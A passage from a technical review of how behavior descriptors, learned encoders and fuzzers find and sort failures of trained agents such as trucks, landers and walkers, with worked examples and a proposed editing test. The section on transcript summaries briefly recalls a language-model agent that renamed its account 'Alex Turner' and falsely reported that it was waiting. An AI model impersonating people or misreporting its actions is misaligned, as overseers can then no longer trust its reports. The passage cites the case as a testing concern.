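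Here n is the number currently stored and K is a constant. At regular intervals, the program also removes all the controllers and adds them back under the current threshold, which deletes any that are now too close to another. A failure stored early in a search could therefore disappear when retraining moves its code too close to another failure's. The driving tester *BehAVExplor* keeps all failed runs in a separate collection, and anyone who uses AURORA for testing should do the same.

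Repeatedly training the encoder can also distort its codes. In a maze test with two-number codes, some robots that stopped close together had codes far apart, which is a form of over-splitting. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder on the same archive, the codes matched the robots' positions better. A tester could also train a new encoder before sorting the final collection.

### The last observation or the whole path

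AURORA can encode any recording, and the choice of recording limits what the code can contain. Grillotti and Cully used three tasks and, in each, used the final position as the hand-made descriptor for comparison.

| Task | What the encoder receives | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | Picture of the maze at the end of the run | 12,288 |
| Six-legged robot | Picture from above at the end of the run | 12,288 |
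| Air hockey | Position of the puck every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds | 100 |

In the first two tasks, the encoder receives only the last observation, so the code, like any other final-state descriptor, cannot distinguish rollouts that reach the same final observation in different ways.

The final picture of the six-legged robot shows its posture as well as its position, and some AURORA runs found ways to make the robot roll onto its back. With codes of more than two numbers, AURORA reached a wider range of final orientations than a search based on the final position did. Two numbers were apparently too few to describe both the robot's position and its orientation.

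In the air-hockey task, a robot arm strikes a puck, which can bounce off the walls and reach the same place by several routes. The encoder receives the puck's whole path. Grillotti and Cully divided the table into 100 cells and, for each cell, measured the share of the table that paths ending there had crossed. Over 20 runs of each method, this share was significantly higher on average for AURORA than for the search that used final positions as descriptors. AURORA had kept several different paths to the same area, which a final-position descriptor would treat as the same behavior.

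The hand-made descriptor led to less varied movements, but they used less energy for a given final position, probably because its archive did not have to hold several paths to each place.

Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, recorded a six-legged robot's entire state. In each run, they took 30 readings of each of 18 quantities (12 joint angles and the position and orientation of the body), or 540 numbers. They then counted the behaviors AURORA had found in three categories: final positions, ways of using the legs to move forward, and ways of rolling onto the back.

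A descriptor made for one category always covered that category better than AURORA did, but the descriptors made for the other two categories covered it no better than AURORA, and often worse. For example, the searches for final positions and for leg use never found a half-roll, while AURORA did. AURORA also covered at least as much as a search that used the averages of the same 18 quantities. This suggests that the learned codes retained useful information that the averages lost, although the experiment did not test whether that information included timing.

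*AutoQD* compares the two kinds of recording more directly, because its benchmark includes two versions of AURORA as baselines. One encodes only the last state of each run. The other, LSTM-Aurora, uses a recurrent network that processes the states in order and updates an internal memory after each one. The memory after the last state gives the descriptor. Both versions produce four numbers and use the same search algorithm. Each pair below lists the last-state encoder first.

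| Task | Grid score, in units of 10⁴ | Vendi score | Vendi score weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.57 / 19.24 | 1.11 / 1.90 | 0.56 / 1.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.35 / 11.38 | 5.80 / 4.83 | 2.39 / 1.71 |
| Hopper | 1.06 / 1.36 | 2.67 / 2.13 | 0.66 / 0.36 |
| Swimmer | 8.05 / 10.26 | 6.75 / 7.21 | 3.09 / 3.82 |
| Walker2d | 7.71 / 12.99 | 2.50 / 4.17 | 1.11 / 2.12 |
| BipedalWalker | 3.00 / 3.36 | 2.88 / 3.36 | 1.12 / 1.67 |

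The whole-path encoder had the higher grid score in all six tasks, but the gap is large compared with the standard errors only in Ant, Walker2d and Hopper. In HalfCheetah, the gap is 0.03, with standard errors of 4.69 and 2.02, so the two versions are effectively tied. The whole-path encoder scored lower on both Vendi measures in HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each figure is an average over only three random seeds.

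The grid score probably favors descriptors based on whole paths, because in every task except Swimmer it sorts policies by how often each foot touches the ground, and a single final state contains little information about that. Even so, using the whole path did not guarantee variety. In Ant, the collection had a Vendi score of 1.90, equivalent to about two different policies, compared with about 39 for the hand-made descriptor.

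### The entropy argument

Grillotti and Cully also give a theoretical reason for encoding full paths. They treat variety as entropy, which measures in bits how much information it takes on average to identify one rollout among those in the collection. The descriptor is a function of the rollout, so the entropy splits into two parts:

H(τ) = H(b) + H(τ | b)

H(b) is the variety in the descriptors, and H(τ | b) is the variety that remains among rollouts with the same descriptor. If the six truck rollouts are equally common, H(τ) is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The final offset splits them into two groups of three, so H(b) is 1 bit and the other 1.58 bits are lost. The maximum offset is the same in all six, so H(b) is 0 and all 2.58 bits are lost.

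Since H(τ | b) can't be negative, H(b) is a lower bound on the variety of the rollouts. The search raises this bound by spreading out the codes. Training the encoder is supposed to narrow the gap between the bound and H(τ), and Grillotti and Cully support this with Fano's inequality:

H(τ | b) ≤ H(e) + P(e) · log |X|

P(e) is the probability that the decoder's version of the rollout differs from the original in any way, H(e) is the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome, and |X| is the number of possible rollouts. If the decoder always rebuilds the rollout exactly, the right side is zero and the code has lost no information.

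*AutoQD* objects that this analysis assumes discrete states, while a robot's joint angles are continuous. Rounding the readings does not help much. Suppose we round each of the robot's 540 readings to one of ten levels, and the decoder gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would still make at least one mistake in 99.6% of rollouts. P(e) is then nearly 1, so the inequality establishes little more than that the loss cannot exceed the total number of bits in a rollout. Training also minimizes the average squared error, which can fall a long way even if the decoder never reproduces a rollout exactly.

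Even without these problems, high entropy is an imperfect goal for a tester, because random sensor noise adds to H(τ) just as different failures do. Rare failures add very little. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a failure of a new kind, knowing which rollouts contain it provides only about 0.011 bits per rollout.

### What reconstruction leaves out

The effect of training on brief failures is easier to see in the reconstruction error itself. For a recording x of T steps and a rebuilt version x̂, the mean squared error is

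MSE = (1/T) · Σ_t (x_t − x̂_t)²

Suppose a truck stays in the center of its lane for 1,000 steps except for a two-step slip to an offset of 4. A decoder that outputs 0 throughout has a mean squared error of 2 × 16 / 1,000 = 0.032. If the readings also contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise adds 0.25, because no short code can store 1,000 random values. Leaving out the only failure in the recording raises the error from 0.25 to about 0.28.

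The slip competes for space in the code with regular differences between rollouts, not with the noise, which the encoder can't compress. If only one rollout in 100 contains a slip, leaving out all the slips adds an average of 0.00032 to the error. If some trucks habitually drive slightly left or right of center, with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters (0.02 decimeters), leaving out this harmless difference adds 0.0004. An encoder with room for only one of the two would therefore reduce the error more by encoding the trucks' offsets.

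Other failures take up more of the recording:

| What the decoder gets wrong | Added error |
|---|---|
| Misses a two-step slip to 4 | 0.032 |
| Misses a return to the center ten steps before the end | 0.16 |
| Treats a steady drift from 0 to 4 as normal driving | 5.3 |

An autoencoder trained this way should therefore preserve slow drift well. A late recovery is harder to preserve, because the decoder gets 990 of the 1,000 steps right even if it reconstructs a rollout in which the truck never returns.

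LSTM-Aurora differs in two relevant ways. It reads only every tenth state, so four out of five two-step slips never reach the encoder. It also trains its decoder by teacher forcing, giving it the true previous sampled state before it predicts the next one. For a truck that drifts by 0.004 decimeters per step, a decoder that repeated the previous sampled state would be off by 0.04 decimeters, a squared error of 0.0016. Noisy readings would make this prediction less accurate, but the decoder could still follow most of the drift without any information about it from the code. The recurrent encoder may therefore lose slow drift that ordinary reconstruction would keep.

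AURORA's loop could make such omissions permanent. AURORA trains its encoder on the rollouts in its archive, and adds rollouts to the archive when their codes are unusual. If the first encoder gives slips the same codes as normal runs, few slips enter the archive, and the next encoder has few examples of them to learn from.

A tester can recover some of this information from the decoder's errors. If the code leaves out a slip, the slip must appear in the difference between the recording and the rebuilt version. Its effect on the mean squared error is only about three times the random variation between noisy 1,000-step rollouts. The largest single-step error is a much clearer signal, at about 4 for the slip and typically 1.7 for noise alone. Adding this error to the descriptor would separate runs with slips from normal runs, but it would not show when the slips happened.

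Grillotti and Cully tried guiding the search by average reconstruction error, choosing parents more often when the autoencoder reconstructed their recordings poorly. This increased coverage early on in both the maze and six-legged robot tasks, but coverage in the robot task fell significantly after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which interfered with the encoder's training. Recording the error without using it to select parents would avoid this problem.

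### Learning which differences lead to success

An autoencoder has no information about which differences matter for a task. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016) instead learned a descriptor from training tasks that a search had already solved, then used it on new tasks of the same kind.

The agents move through randomly generated mazes. Each agent has six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal, all either on or off, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The starting descriptor is a table of how often the agent chose each action for each combination of sensor readings, which makes 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If a combination never occurs, each action gets 1/3.

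Meyerson and colleagues first ran novelty search with this table on the training mazes. From each successful search, they saved the first behavior tried and the behavior that solved the maze. They then gave feature k the weight

w_k = (1/|S|) · Σ_s |s_k − ī_k|ᵖ

where S is the set of successful behaviors and ī is the average initial behavior. The new descriptor multiplies each feature by its weight. With p = 8, the value they used, a feature that differs by 0.5 gets 256 times the weight of one that differs by 0.25. Most of the ten features with the highest weights in one version were actions that go against heading straight for the goal, which an agent needs in order to get around walls.

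The tests covered six types of maze, with up to 5,000 new mazes for each type. Novelty search with these weights solved more mazes of every type than a goal-directed search did. It also did better than novelty search with the final position, the sequence of actions or the unweighted table.

The weights helped most in mazes that opened onto a forest, where the agents had six extra sensors for trees and novelty search did much worse with the unweighted table. The weights worked better when the training mazes were closed and the agents never saw a tree during training. Features involving trees then never differed between initial and successful behaviors, so their weights were zero and the search ignored them.

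Ignoring trees helps an agent whose goal is inside the maze. In failure search, the same effect could hide new failures, because any feature that never varied in the training data gets no weight. For example, if no truck in the training set failed to detect the lane markings, the descriptor would not record that failure when it first occurred.

A tester also needs a different comparison, because the closest equivalent, comparing passing runs with failing ones, favors features that all failures share. The table applies this comparison to the six truck rollouts, with a faultless truck as the passing run, offsets divided by 4, and p = 1. The last column uses another formula that Meyerson and colleagues tried. They used it to measure how much each feature varies among the successes, and here it is applied to the failures.

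| Feature | Weight from passing and failing runs | Weight from variation among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum offset | 1 | 0 |
| Final offset | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first formula favors the maximum offset, which can't separate any of the six failures. The second drops it and keeps the final offset. In the maze experiments, the first formula always did better, so the best formula for finding successes may be the wrong one for sorting failures. But the second formula also gives weight to harmless variation. To filter out that variation, the tester needs several failures with known causes. The tester can then favor features that differ between causes but vary little within each cause.

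Event times or time-series features would be a better basis for the weights than the table of actions. A fixed controller that reacts only to its current sensor readings always responds to the same readings in the same way, so the table would show which situations occurred, but not when they occurred or how long they lasted.

### Weights, labels and human judgments

Another approach is to keep the autoencoder and change the distances between its codes. Grillotti and Cully (2022) did this with RUDA, an extension of AURORA, in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*. Every ten iterations, RUDA uses the archive to solve a task and saves the most useful controllers, such as the ten that moved farthest forward. It then gives each new controller a relevance score of 1 divided by its mean distance to the 15 nearest saved controllers, and multiplies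 the controller's distances by this score.

For example, suppose a new controller is 0.1 from its nearest neighbor in the archive. If its mean distance to the saved controllers is 0.2, its relevance is 5 and the adjusted distance is 0.5. If the mean distance is 2, the adjusted distance is 0.05. The archive therefore stores more controllers in useful regions and fewer elsewhere.

In the forward-movement task, RUDA found fewer kinds of leg movement overall than AURORA, but more among the robots that traveled at least 1.4 meters. A tester who saved failures instead of useful controllers could get a more detailed collection around known failures, but a less detailed one around unfamiliar failures. RUDA can't restore information the encoder has left out, because if two failures have the same code, the distance between them is 0 whatever the multiplier.

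To keep a failure in the code, the tester has to change the training, for example by counting errors more heavily at steps that violate the requirement. With a weight of 100, leaving out the two-step slip would add 3.2 to the training loss instead of 0.032. The extra weight would have to start at the warning level, though, to help separate the slow drift from the sudden exit.

The tester could also use labels by training the network to predict the onset and duration of each violation from the code. But if a program can already compute these numbers, it is simpler to add them directly to the descriptor. Labels are more useful when they contain something a program can't measure, such as the cause an engineer found after investigating a failure.

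People can also supply the distances. *AutoQD* cites earlier work that uses human data to define descriptors. In one common method, a person looks at three rollouts and decides whether x is more like y or more like z. If the answer is y, training reduces the loss

max{0, m + dist(x, y) − dist(x, z)}

which is zero once z is farther from x than y is, by a margin of at least m. The six truck rollouts allow 60 such questions, but 100 failures allow 485,100, so people could answer only a small sample. They may also overlook a two-step slip in a plot of 3,000 steps, and the network would then learn to overlook it too. Showing the violation at a larger scale next to the full plot should help.

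### Summaries and embeddings of transcripts

When the agent is a language model, its rollout is mostly text, and the tester can use a second language model to describe it. One method converts each message into an embedding, a vector that is similar for messages with similar meanings, and then averages the embeddings. Like the truck's average offset, this average ignores order. If every embedding has length 1, changing one message out of 200 moves the average by at most 0.01, so a one-message correction near the end would barely change it.

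The tester can instead ask the second model for a short summary and convert that into a vector. A summary can express order, for example that the agent noticed its mistake just before the end and corrected it. But it may omit the correction, and there is no reconstruction error to reveal the omission. Gradual changes may be even easier to miss. In the stock-trading experiments described earlier, each purchase might look reasonable on its own, and the drift appears only when someone compares amounts across quarters.

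Summaries can also repeat an agent's false statements. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" did so only once but reported many times that it was waiting. A summary based on those reports might omit the renaming and describe an unresponsive coworker, so the run would look like one in which a real coworker never answered.

The descriptor would also depend on which model writes the summary. The two language models in *BenchTrace* agreed only to a limited extent on the type of each failure, and free-form summaries leave even more room for disagreement. A tester could reduce this dependence by asking for specific items instead: the step where the first error occurred, the step where it became visible, whether a later action removed its effects, and the state at the end. A person or a program can check each item against the transcript, and the descriptor then records a late correction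 separately, however long the rollout is.

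## What failure searches show, and how to test a descriptor

The six truck rollouts show which failures a descriptor can separate in principle. Researchers have to run a search on trained agents to find out whether the descriptor also helps it find more kinds of failure. Few have done so, and most of them compared search methods rather than descriptors.

### Three trained agents

The most direct evidence comes from Mazouni and colleagues, who searched for failures of fully trained agents controlling a landing spacecraft (Lunar Lander), a two-legged robot (Bipedal Walker) and a taxi. Each scenario set the initial force on the spacecraft, the obstacles in the walker's path, or the taxi's starting cell, passenger's cell and destination. The spacecraft failed if it crashed or left the screen, the walker if its body hit the ground, and the taxi if it drove into a wall or tried an illegal action,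 such as dropping off a passenger it had not picked up.

The descriptors were the spacecraft's position and vertical speed at first touch, the walker's average position and body angle, and the taxi's two action counts. MAP-Elites used a 50-by-50 grid and kept the run with the lowest total reward in each cell. Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with novelty search, random testing and the tool MDPFuzz. Each method ran 5,000 tests for each of ten random seeds.

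### How MDPFuzz recognizes a new run

*MDPFuzz* (2021) introduced the tool as a faster alternative to comparing paths one by one. On a driving agent, comparing a new 100-step run with 1,000 stored runs took 54 seconds. MDPFuzz took a quarter of a second, however many runs it had already seen, because it only estimates how likely the new sequence of states is:

p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · Π_t p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t)

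Each fraction is the probability density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz estimates these densities with two Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell-shaped curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. If the result is below a threshold, normally 0.01, the run counts as new. MDPFuzz then keeps the run's scenario as a parent and updates the mixtures so that similar runs look less new. It also keeps a scenario if the agent earned a lower reward than in the parent scenario.

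The formula depends only on the first state and the moves between neighboring states. Truck rollouts A and B start in the same state and contain the same moves, so they always get the same value. A realistic slow drift would probably look ordinary, because each small move is likely given the state before it.

Another problem is that the product of the fractions can become extremely large or small over a long rollout. If the fractions average 1.1, their product over 1,000 steps is about 10⁴¹, and if they average 0.9, it is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that most values were close to zero or infinity, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

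They also found serious bugs in the original code and rewrote the tool. In seven tasks, a version without the likelihood found at least as many failures as the full tool, and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. But this study mainly counted failures, so the likelihood may still have added some variety to the failures found.

### Varied landings and similar crashes

The table gives Mazouni and colleagues' results relative to random testing.

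| | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Failures, Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Failures, Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Cells with a failure, Lunar Lander | 189% more | 138% more | no significant difference |

In the other two tasks, no method filled significantly more cells with failures than random testing did.

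Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failed runs, because a cell count favors methods that search the same cells. For each failure, they measured the average distance to the three most similar final states. In Lunar Lander, this distance was up to 30% smaller for the quality-diversity searches than for random testing, even though the searches had found many more failures by cell count.

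Their explanation is that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but later crashed in much the same way. A spacecraft that first lands away from the pad still has to glide to it and may hit the same edge of the landscape each time. With MDPFuzz, the spacecraft seemed to make similar landings but crash at slightly more varied edges.

This explanation is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. Nearest-neighbor distance also shrinks when a search finds more failures in the same region. Three times as many failures, spread evenly over the same region, would be about 42% closer together if they varied in two dimensions and 31% closer if they varied in three. The 30% decrease could therefore come entirely from the larger number of failures. Comparing random samples of the same size from each method would avoid this problem.

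The increase in filled cells also needs careful interpretation, because MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many failures as random testing and filled about 2.9 times as many cells with them. Each failure was therefore about as likely to fill a new cell under either method. The total numbers of failures were probably small. In the replication study, a Lunar Lander agent from the same public collection failed in about 0.5% of four million evenly spaced scenarios. At that rate, random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, few enough for most of them to fall in separate cells.

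This descriptor leaves out everything that happens after first touch. Suppose two spacecraft touch down in the same way, but one tips over and crashes while the other nearly tips over and recovers. Both rollouts belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would probably keep the crash, because it earns less reward, and discard the recovery.

### Four descriptors for one walker

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker tests with three other pairs of averages. The quantities they could average included the force on the joints, hip angle and speed, and how often both feet were off the ground.

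The choice of pair mattered a great deal to novelty search, which found about 20% fewer failures than random testing with one pair and 90% more with another. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with all four pairs, though only 11.5% more in the worst case. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this stability to its use of reward, which gives the search some direction even when the descriptor is unhelpful.

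The choice of pair had no significant effect on how many cells contained failures, so the extra failures may have been mostly repeats, at least as measured by these descriptors. All four pairs are averages over the whole run, so the experiment tested which quantities to average but not whether to preserve their order over time.

The simulators were also deterministic. A fixed random seed gave the spacecraft the same landscape in every test, so the search could find only failures that occur under that seed. If the simulators included randomness, the same scenario could land in different cells on different runs and fail in only some of them.

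### Rewarding dissimilar paths

A search can also reward differences between paths directly. Adaptive stress testing controls the agent's surroundings, such as pedestrians and sensor noise, and looks for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where the a's are the changes the search makes and E is the set of failure states. Nothing in this formula favors variety, so the search tends to return the same kind of failure repeatedly.

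Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added a reward for dissimilar paths. Their program cuts each path into n segments, replaces every segment by its center c, and compares the centers in order:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) · Σ_i |c₁,ᵢ − c₂,ᵢ|

The reward for a new failure is proportional to its average distance from the best failures found so far. In the test, two cars approached a crosswalk where two pedestrians were about to cross. Each version of the search returned 25 failures.

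| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The new types of failure are more useful to an engineer than a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, which the car can do nothing about. The types also depend on who caused the failure, so their count is not just another measure of the distance that the search rewarded. But this result comes from one scenario, and Corso and colleagues did not try other distances.

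With five segments of two steps each, the truck's slow drift (D) is clearly separated from the sudden exit (F), at a distance of 1.2. The early slip (A) is 1.6 from the late one (B), while B is 0.8 from F. As with lockstep distance, changing when a slip happens affects the distance more than failing to recover from it. Stress testing also ends a run at the first failure, so it cannot separate A from C, the late recovery.

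### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare more search methods, but several measure variety in the scenarios, not in what the agent does. Bartlett and colleagues tried two such measures: a scenario's average distance from those already selected, and its distance from the nearest cluster of scenarios. For the parking agent, a search that balanced variety against the predicted chance of failure found a median of 7 distinct failures per run with either measure. An earlier tool that considered only the chance of failure found more failures (14.5 against 10) but only 5 distinct ones.

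Bartlett and colleagues added zeros to the shorter paths before clustering them, so their count of distinct failures has the padding problem described earlier.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues counted clusters of both scenarios and paths. They gave six methods 12 hours per task and repeated each search five times. In the table, "Quality-diversity" is the method of Mazouni and colleagues, and "MDPFuzz" is an updated version of the original MDPFuzz. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs, CureFuzz favors scenarios that a neural network finds hard to predict, and G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model.

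| Method | Walker: crashes | Scenario clusters | Path clusters | CARLA: crashes | Scenario clusters | Path clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
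| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of path. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz had the most varied scenarios but only two path clusters, while random testing had two scenario clusters and almost 16 path clusters. A tester who wants varied behavior should therefore measure the behavior directly. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that quality-diversity search finds many failures but has low diversity. It measured the diversity of the scenarios, so this finding may not apply to the agents' behavior.

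Many of the values are exactly 2.0, probably because the clustering method needs at least two clusters and adds more only if they improve the grouping by 20%. To see what the clusters meant, Kang and colleagues examined four of the walker's falls. The two from one cluster were forward falls at low speed, and the two from another were backward falls after the robot failed to regain its support. This is encouraging, but four falls are a very small sample.

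Kang and colleagues also retrained the walker on each method's crashes and ran all six searches again. After the walker trained on the quality-diversity search's crashes, that search found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved the walker against all six searches, though those crashes formed only two path clusters. So the number of clusters did not predict how useful a set of crashes was for repairing the walker.

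*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the video game NHL26, still defines diversity by the agent's final state.

None of these experiments isolates late recovery or slow drift, though late recoveries may be common. *MDPFuzz* describes 1,000 driving runs of 100 frames each, with the steering forced fully left or right in a single frame. None of these runs ended in a collision, and only 11.5% did when half the frames were forced. MDPFuzz counts only crashes and similarly severe states as failures, so a car that swerves out of its lane and returns would not count as a failure. *BehAVExplor*, the driving tester with temporal features, varied its time window, but its failure categories were not designed to separate drifts or late recoveries.

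### Editing known failures

A tester can check a descriptor for these blind spots before running a search. The test proposed below uses recorded failures and needs no new simulations, but it is not an established method.

1. Choose several recorded failures and keep them at full length.
2. Make edited copies of each one. Shuffle the steps, move the violation later, lengthen it, or replace a sudden jump with a ramp that ends at the same value.
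3. Make copies with harmless changes too, such as new sensor noise or a delay of one step.
4. Compute the descriptor of every copy and record whether it lands in the same cell as the original.

The tester should decide which edits matter before starting. Someone looking for start-up faults needs early and late slips in different cells, while someone who only wants to know how sharply the truck swerves may prefer them in the same cell. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's terms, an edit that matters but leaves the cell unchanged reveals strong aliasing, and an edit that doesn't matter but changes the cell reveals overdiscrimination.

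The six truck rollouts already include an example of each of the four edits. Shuffling D can produce E, and lengthening A's slip from two steps to eight produces C. Moving A's slip six steps later produces B, and replacing F's jump with a ramp produces D. The table shows the last two edits for four pairs of numbers. Slope cells are 0.2 wide, as before, and the other cells are narrow enough to separate the values shown.

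| Descriptor | Slip moved later (A to B) | Jump replaced by ramp (F to D) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum and final offset | (4, 0) to (4, 0), same cell | (4, 4) to (4, 4), same cell |
| Average and final offset | (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 0), same cell | (0.8, 4) to (2.0, 4), new cell |
| First onset and steps in violation | (2, 2) to (8, 2), new cell | (9, 2) to (9, 2), same cell |
| Slope and largest step | (−0.29, 4) to (0.29, 4), new cell | (0.39, 4) to (0.48, 1), new cell |

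Slope and largest step pass both tests here only because the rollouts are short. In a 3,000-step rollout, moving a two-step slip from step 100 to step 2,900 changes the slope from about −0.000005 to 0.000005. A steady drift from 0 to 4 is hundreds of times steeper, so a grid wide enough to include such drifts would normally put both slips in the same cell.

If a cell boundary lay at zero, the two slips would fall in different cells, and the descriptor would appear to pass. Testing the harmless copies would expose the mistake, because new noise would often move a copy across the same boundary. With independent noise of 0.5 decimeters, the slope's random error is about 0.00001, as large as the difference between the early slip and the late one. The tester should therefore report two rates, one for edits that matter and one for harmless edits. If 90% of the edits that matter change the cell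 but 80% of the harmless ones do too, the descriptor mostly registers noise.

Some of the test's results for Mazouni and colleagues' descriptors are also clear without calculation. Edits after the spacecraft's first touch cannot change its cell, even if they turn a crash into a recovery. Shuffling the walker's steps or moving a stumble later does not change its averages. The taxi's descriptor is the same whether it wastes five moves at the start or just before picking up its passenger.

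Some edited recordings could never occur in reality. Shuffling a robot's states produces positions that do not match its speeds, and moving a truck's lane departure later ignores that the truck would by then be on a different piece of road. These errors matter little for an average or an event count, but a learned encoder may respond unpredictably to a recording unlike any in its training data. To test an encoder, the tester should instead edit the scenario and rerun it. For example, the tester can make a gust come later or last longer, or replace a sudden loss of the lane markings with a small steering bias.

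### Several descriptors side by side

If no pair passes every test that matters, the tester can combine pairs that fail different tests. In the table, average offset and final offset separate the drift from the sudden exit, while onset and duration separate the early slip from the late one.

With 50 intervals for each number, a single grid of all four has 6.25 million cells, so a search of 5,000 tests would fill fewer than one cell in a thousand. Two separate grids, as in the maze experiments with two descriptors, have only 5,000 cells in total, and a run is kept if it wins a cell in either grid.

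Suppose the trucks arrive in the same order as before (D, A, C, B, E, F), and the number of steps in violation again determines which truck keeps a cell. The onset grid accepts D, A, C, B and E, but rejects F because it ties with D. The grid of averages accepts D, A, C and F. Together, the two grids keep all six failures, whereas the grid for maximum offset kept only C.

Separate grids can still lose a failure that is unusual only in its combination of values. Suppose another truck, H, leaves its lane for one step at step 4 and again at step 10, and has the same average and final offset as F. If D and H arrive before F, D fills F's cell in one grid and H fills it in the other, so neither grid stores F. A single grid over all four numbers would keep F, because no stored failure matches it on all four.

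Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, extend the idea to many grids. They ask a language model, GPT-4o, for a set of moments in a run and a separate set of quantities to measure. For picking up a mug, it proposed four of each:

| Moments | Quantities |
|---|---|
| First step | Position of the gripper |
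| First contact between gripper and mug | Orientation of the gripper |
| First step at which the mug is off the table | Position of the mug |
| Last step | Whether the mug touches the gripper and the floor |

Each combination of a moment and a quantity is a descriptor with its own grid, which makes 16 grids. Each new movement competes in all of them, and parents for the next round come from every grid. If a moment never occurs, its function returns no value rather than zero.

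On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, Garrabé and colleagues compared this method with searches that used one descriptor, either written by an expert or proposed by the language model. They measured variety by counting the cells in the expert's grid that successful movements filled.

| Task | Many grids | One descriptor, language model | One descriptor, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a mug | 375.5 | 140.5 | 5.8 |
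| Open a drawer | 334.4 | 97.0 | 113.2 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 140.6 | 137.6 | 109.8 |

All three methods tied in the tap task, and the largest gains came in the two harder tasks. Garrabé and colleagues suggest that some grids fill quickly and give the search many successful movements to build on, while others preserve the differences that matter to the user. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 180.5 cells over five runs of the mug task. The method also chose among three performance measures, so the gains may not come entirely from the extra grids. The search was also for successful movements rather than failures.

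A tester could use the same scheme for the truck, with moments such as the first warning, the first violation and the last step. The step number should be one of the quantities, because the earlier snapshots of the first violation could not separate A from B without it. The duration of each violation would need a separate grid, because it can't be measured at a single moment.

Adding grids also makes over-splitting more likely. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of moving a run to a new cell in each of 16 grids, and the grids respond independently, it has a 56% chance of moving the run in at least one of them. The editing test can help limit the number of grids. The tester can start with the pair that passes the most tests and add another only if it separates an edit that matters and that all the existing grids miss.
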